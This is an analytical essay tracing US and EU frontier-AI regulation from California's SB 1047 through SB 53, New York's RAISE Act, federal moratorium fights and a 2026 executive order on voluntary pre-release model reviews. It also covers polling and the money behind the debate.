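State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have forbidden a developer to release such a model if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Before training began, the developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down. The bill was stricter than a disclosure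 requirement, but the developer would have assessed the risk itself and would not have needed official approval.

Opponents argued mainly that the bill would hurt innovation and help China. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a website claiming the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". OpenAI wanted Congress to make the rules and predicted that the bill would drive companies out of California. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) reports that eight members of Congress asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill, and that Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill.

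Some opponents of the bill claimed that developers could go to prison, because an early version required them to certify their compliance to a new state agency under penalty of perjury. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator organised a letter claiming that a developer could end up in jail merely for not foreseeing how other people would misuse its software. That was false. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest but wrong prediction would not count. a16z's *SB 1047* claimed more narrowly that developers could be jailed for misrepresenting a model's abilities to the agency, which was true if they did so deliberately. Legislators replaced the criminal penalty with a civil one before the bill reached Newsom.

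Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) examines three other disputes, including critics' claim that developers would have to guarantee their models' safety. Researchers at Caltech called such a guarantee "virtually impossible". The bill required only "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. Legislators still changed the standard to "reasonable care", which is more familiar to courts but probably less demanding.

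Critics also said that the bill would regulate start-ups directly, although hardly any start-up could spend $100 million on training a model. In a letter, House Science Committee Democrats made the stronger argument that the bill could hurt small companies indirectly. These companies build on models that large developers publish, and those developers might stop publishing if the law held them responsible for other people's misuse.

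The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", would destroy open-source AI. The complaint was partly fair. Wiener had already amended the bill to exclude copies outside the developer's control, but one sentence still seemed to cover every large model. The final version corrected that sentence.

Exaggerated claims therefore probably helped to weaken the bill, but the most important amendment addressed a specific objection from Anthropic, that the attorney general could sue a developer for negligence before any disaster happened. After the change, the attorney general could sue only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

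Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people used a model in a high-risk setting. The bill could therefore give the public "a false sense of security" while possibly limiting innovation. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

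SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after his veto, kept the same computing threshold and put most of its duties on the largest companies, even though his main argument in the veto message was against the earlier bill's focus on large models. A law that answered that argument should have covered smaller models or dangerous uses. Most of the duties SB 53 dropped were ones developers had called burdensome, so the changes fit the industry's complaints better than Newsom's stated reason.

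Expert advice is another possible explanation. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, how California should regulate frontier models. They recommended openness and a policy of "trust but verify", which fits the disclosure duties in SB 53. But their report also favoured independent risk assessment, and SB 53 requires no outside audit, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The experts' advice therefore explains the disclosure duties better than the lack of an audit requirement.

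Some of the change was only in presentation. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) lists a plan for a public computing cluster under the heading "Innovation". SB 1047 had included the same plan.

### New York adopts California's version

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after reaching a deal with legislators to change it. In a memorandum at the signing, she complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", Davis Wright Tremaine reports. According to City & State (2025), she opened negotiations with a proposal that matched SB 53 almost word for word, and legislators won back only a few stronger provisions.

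The table draws on comparisons in *California's SB 53* (Future of Privacy Forum), *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (Cooley, 2026) and *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | RAISE Act before the deal | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
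| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | Yes, in the original bill | No |
| Time to report a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of the cost of training compute | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | 30% of the cost of training compute | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

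The highest fines under SB 1047 for a model that cost $100 million to train would have been $10 million and $30 million, the same as in the stricter New York bill. Both states removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the provision that came closest to giving them the power to stop a model.

Hochul's stated concern was clarity, but copying California also addressed the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, since a developer that already complies with SB 53 has little more to do in New York. She may also have wanted to avoid a fight with Washington. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* notes that hers was the first major state AI law to pass after President Trump ordered federal action against such laws. The patchwork argument does not always lead to weaker rules, since Illinois started from much the same model and restored the yearly audit.

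### The end of Biden's order and the AI Safety Institute

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it, raising both the innovation and censorship objections by claiming that the order "hinders AI Innovation" and imposes "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology.

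Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. He also revoked dozens of Biden's other orders that day, so he might well have revoked this one even without concerns about its effect on innovation. But the administration kept using the innovation argument. At a Paris summit a few weeks later, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and argued that the countries that built AI would win, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

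In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security" for far too long. This criticism did not accurately describe the institute's testing, which was voluntary and did not let officials change a model's answers.

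The new name replaced "safety" with "standards and innovation", and Lutnick's department also tasked the centre with resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. But the centre kept testing models for cyber and biological hazards. Görgen (2026) reports in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that CAISI had completed 40 pre-release evaluations by May 2026, when it also announced agreements with three more developers. In this case, the censorship framing changed the agency's name and mission much more than its tests.

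### Two attempts to stop state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China. Senators then tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, so a state that kept regulating AI could lose funds.

Opponents of the moratorium on state AI laws warned that states would lose laws protecting children from harmful chatbots and musicians from AI copies of their voices. These concerns led Republican governors and state attorneys general to join Democrats in opposing it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with Senator Ted Cruz but then abandoned it because she thought it did too little to protect children and artists. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove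 the moratorium.

The vote makes opposition to the moratorium look stronger than it was, because Cruz and other supporters also voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. Still, Republicans had split over the moratorium, with some more persuaded by arguments about children and states' rights than by the argument about China. Frontier safety played a smaller part in the campaign against the moratorium, although it would also have blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

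In December 2025, Trump turned to an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states' broadband funding. In it, he objected to both costs to industry and ideological bias in models' answers.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order, New York completed its amendments in March 2026, and Illinois passed its own act. The order probably encouraged the Justice Department to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, but that lawsuit was only one reason the state replaced its law. The White House still needed Congress to override state rules, and in March 2026 it published a policy framework urging legislators to do so, according to PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026).

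### Europe's Digital Omnibus

The European Union also delayed some of its rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, amendments meant to simplify digital law and make European companies more competitive. The Council and Parliament provisionally agreed on the AI part on 7 May 2026. That part has been in force since 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

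The deal delayed most duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, the delay was 12 months, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Competitiveness was a prominent argument for the delay, but the technical standards that companies needed were also late, and without them many companies would not have known how to comply. The delay did not apply to the duty to evaluate the most powerful general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025. The same amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, even though it came from a campaign to simplify the law.

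### How Trump's order lost 60 days

The American debate changed in April 2026, after Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public. On 4 May, The New York Times reported that the White House was considering mandatory government oversight of models before release, according to an AFP story in Citizen Digital, *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026). According to Axios, the options included a formal government review, or a system that would give officials first access to a model without letting them block its release.

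Two days later Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, gave opponents a vivid comparison when he said that future models should be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reports. Companies had been expecting some kind of security check, but this sounded like years of trials.

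The White House retreated within a day. Chief of staff Susie Wiles wrote that the government was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", and an unnamed senior official said that Hassett's words had been taken "out of context a little bit". Daniel Castro warned in the same Politico story, reprinted in Simple News Channel's *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026), that a company could suffer badly if its rival got approval weeks or months earlier.

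By 20 May officials had drafted an executive order. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, reported that the draft made vetting voluntary and postponed deciding what to do if a model failed. The White House invited technology executives to a signing the next afternoon, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some were already on their way to Washington.

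David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March but still attended briefings on the AI executive order, phoned President Trump to object to it. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Sacks had earlier indicated he would not oppose the order. He now argued that a voluntary review could become a licence in practice, that a future administration could make it compulsory, and that delays would help China. Trump gave reporters the argument about China, saying that the order "gets in the way" of America's lead.

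Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also spoke to Trump before the cancellation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). One of its sources dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted", "doomers" being a mocking name for people who fear that AI will cause a disaster. The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026) reports that Musk denied killing the order. Anthropic and OpenAI had both supported the voluntary system.

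The cancellation may have had other causes. Some reports said leading chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies. People in the industry asked why the Treasury had such a large role in cybersecurity, and whether a company could still share its model with allied governments during the 90 days. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation". Sacks's call seems to have decided the timing, but Trump already agreed with much of what Sacks said.

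That week, by contrast, Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other conservatives urged the president to require testing and approval of powerful models. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes three groups inside the administration. Sacks wanted lighter rules, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions to keep models like Mythos away from China. Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured voluntary early access. Officials therefore used fear of China to argue both for releasing models quickly and for controlling them.

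Trump signed a revised order in private on 2 June, after discussing it with Sacks and White House staff the day before.

### Whether the cancelled draft was mandatory

Several reports of the signing gave the impression that Sacks had turned a mandatory review into a voluntary one. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* described the earlier draft as a "90-day mandatory" review. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reported that Sacks had secured a voluntary framework while others pushed to make it mandatory.

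The leaked draft in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* was already voluntary, and its clause against mandatory licensing matches, word for word, the one in the order that the White House published in June.

| | Draft cancelled on 21 May | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government access before release to trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
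| Official who designates covered models | Director of the National Security Agency | Director of the National Security Agency |
| Clause against mandatory licensing | Yes | Yes, in identical words |
| Consequence for a model that does badly | None stated | None stated |
| Commerce Secretary | Not mentioned | Consulted, through the director of the standards agency NIST |

The confusion probably comes from mixing up two stages. Officials reportedly considered compulsory reviews in early May, as Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) notes, but they dropped the idea before Trump was due to sign. Axios also reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, pushed for the clause against licensing. If so, they won that argument before 21 May. Görgen's account supports this order of events, because in it Sacks was still worried about compulsory reviews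 after officials had rewritten the draft to forbid them.

The main change after the cancellation was therefore the loss of 60 days of possible government access. A shorter review could reduce testers' workload and would make companies more willing to take part. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention a recent period in which companies released six models in three months, and doubt that CAISI has the staff to review so many. At that pace, 90-day reviews would leave about six models under review at any time, and 30-day reviews about two. But 90 days was a maximum, and a developer could have offered less time or declined altogether.

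A comment in BGR Group's analysis suggests that Sacks won the battle over the delay but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same order. That is a fair description of the text. Sacks presented the order as a victory and wrote that it was not an "FDA for AI", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the White House also denied overseeing all new models and called that idea "government overreach".

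By then, everyone in the administration needed to deny Hassett's comparison. It may have made even a voluntary review harder to defend, although no public draft resembled the FDA's system. The denials also did little to limit what officials could do under other laws, and ten days later the government used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5.

Treating the danger as a matter of national security attracted allies who would never have supported a general AI regulator, but it also gave an intelligence agency the decisive role in the executive order. Görgen objects that the FDA publishes its evaluations and people can challenge its decisions in court, whereas secrecy is normal for the National Security Agency. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute also raised the censorship argument, warning in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) that such open-ended orders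 can lead to official control over "content-related matters". Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order did almost nothing to protect Americans.

### What voters say they want

Public opinion does not explain why legislators and officials removed these powers. On 22 May, the day after the cancelled signing, the Future of Life Institute published a poll of Republican voters. In it, 79% wanted the government to test models for safety before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threatened national security. The institute campaigns against the dangers of AI. As Kahn reports them, neither question mentioned delay or any other drawback.

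A Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with competition with China, did ask whether people would accept slower AI development. Among 3,128 American adults surveyed in April and May 2025, 80% preferred to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest development with fewer rules. This is better evidence that people will accept some delay. But the question combined safety with data security, which is popular in its own right, and left out how long the delay would be and whether China would gain from it.

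Polls on SB 1047 show how much wording can affect the results. In three polls in July and August 2024, the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, told Californians that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken precautions. Support ranged from 59% to 70%. The California Chamber of Commerce instead described a new state agency, fines for small start-ups and companies that might leave the state. In its poll, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

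The results differ by at least 31 percentage points, but wording may not explain the whole difference because the polls used different samples. Randomly assigning the two descriptions to people in the same survey would have isolated the effect of wording. The Chamber's poll also partly measured how people react to a misleading description, because its claim about small start-ups was untrue of nearly all of them.

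Legislators may respond to framing differently from voters. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested this in a field experiment with 7,355 American state legislators, published in 2023. Working with an AI policy organisation, they emailed some legislators a story about AI and others expert information. The two kinds of email attracted about the same engagement. This helps explain why a story about developers going to jail could compete with a careful reading of the bill, although the experiment measured interest in the emails, not votes.

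### Money on both sides

Voters rarely choose a candidate because of AI policy, so well-funded groups can have more influence than expected from polls alone. Leading the Future, a political group opposed to strict state rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In November it chose its first target, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the State Assembly and was running for Congress. Hochul negotiated her changes to the act in December.

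That timing makes influence plausible but does not prove it. According to City & State, the earlier changes to SB 53 resulted from pressure by "wealthy and powerful AI developers", and a governor would probably know that a large local industry dislikes a bill even without an advertising campaign.

Supporters of AI regulation also have money. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Görgen reports that Anthropic's first-quarter lobbying costs rose from $360,000 in 2025 to $1.6 million in 2026. The donation and the lobbying costs are not directly comparable, because election spending and lobbying are separate activities, but they show that AI companies no longer spend only to prevent regulation.

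### The return of the power to block

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call, Axios reported. Two years earlier, Altman's company, OpenAI, had warned that SB 1047 would drive developers out of California. Amodei's November plan went further than his September call and would let the government block training or release.

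Congress had started to move in the same direction. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill for compulsory federal evaluations in September 2025, and after Trump signed the June order, Hawley said he "would go farther" and make reviews mandatory. By December 2026, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would all have let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would openly require approval, a requirement Wiener had repeatedly denied was in SB 1047 in the summer of 2024. None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Trump's December order had tried to get rid of.

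New evidence probably did more than new slogans to bring this about. In 2024, House Science Committee Democrats complained that SB 1047 dealt with "hypothetical risks rather than demonstrable risks". By autumn 2026, the July incident at AISI and GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox had demonstrated some of those risks. Opponents can still use the argument about China, but it is harder for them to dismiss the danger as something only doomers believe in.

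The proposals are still far from becoming law. Transformer reported in early December that the SAFE AI draft had one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
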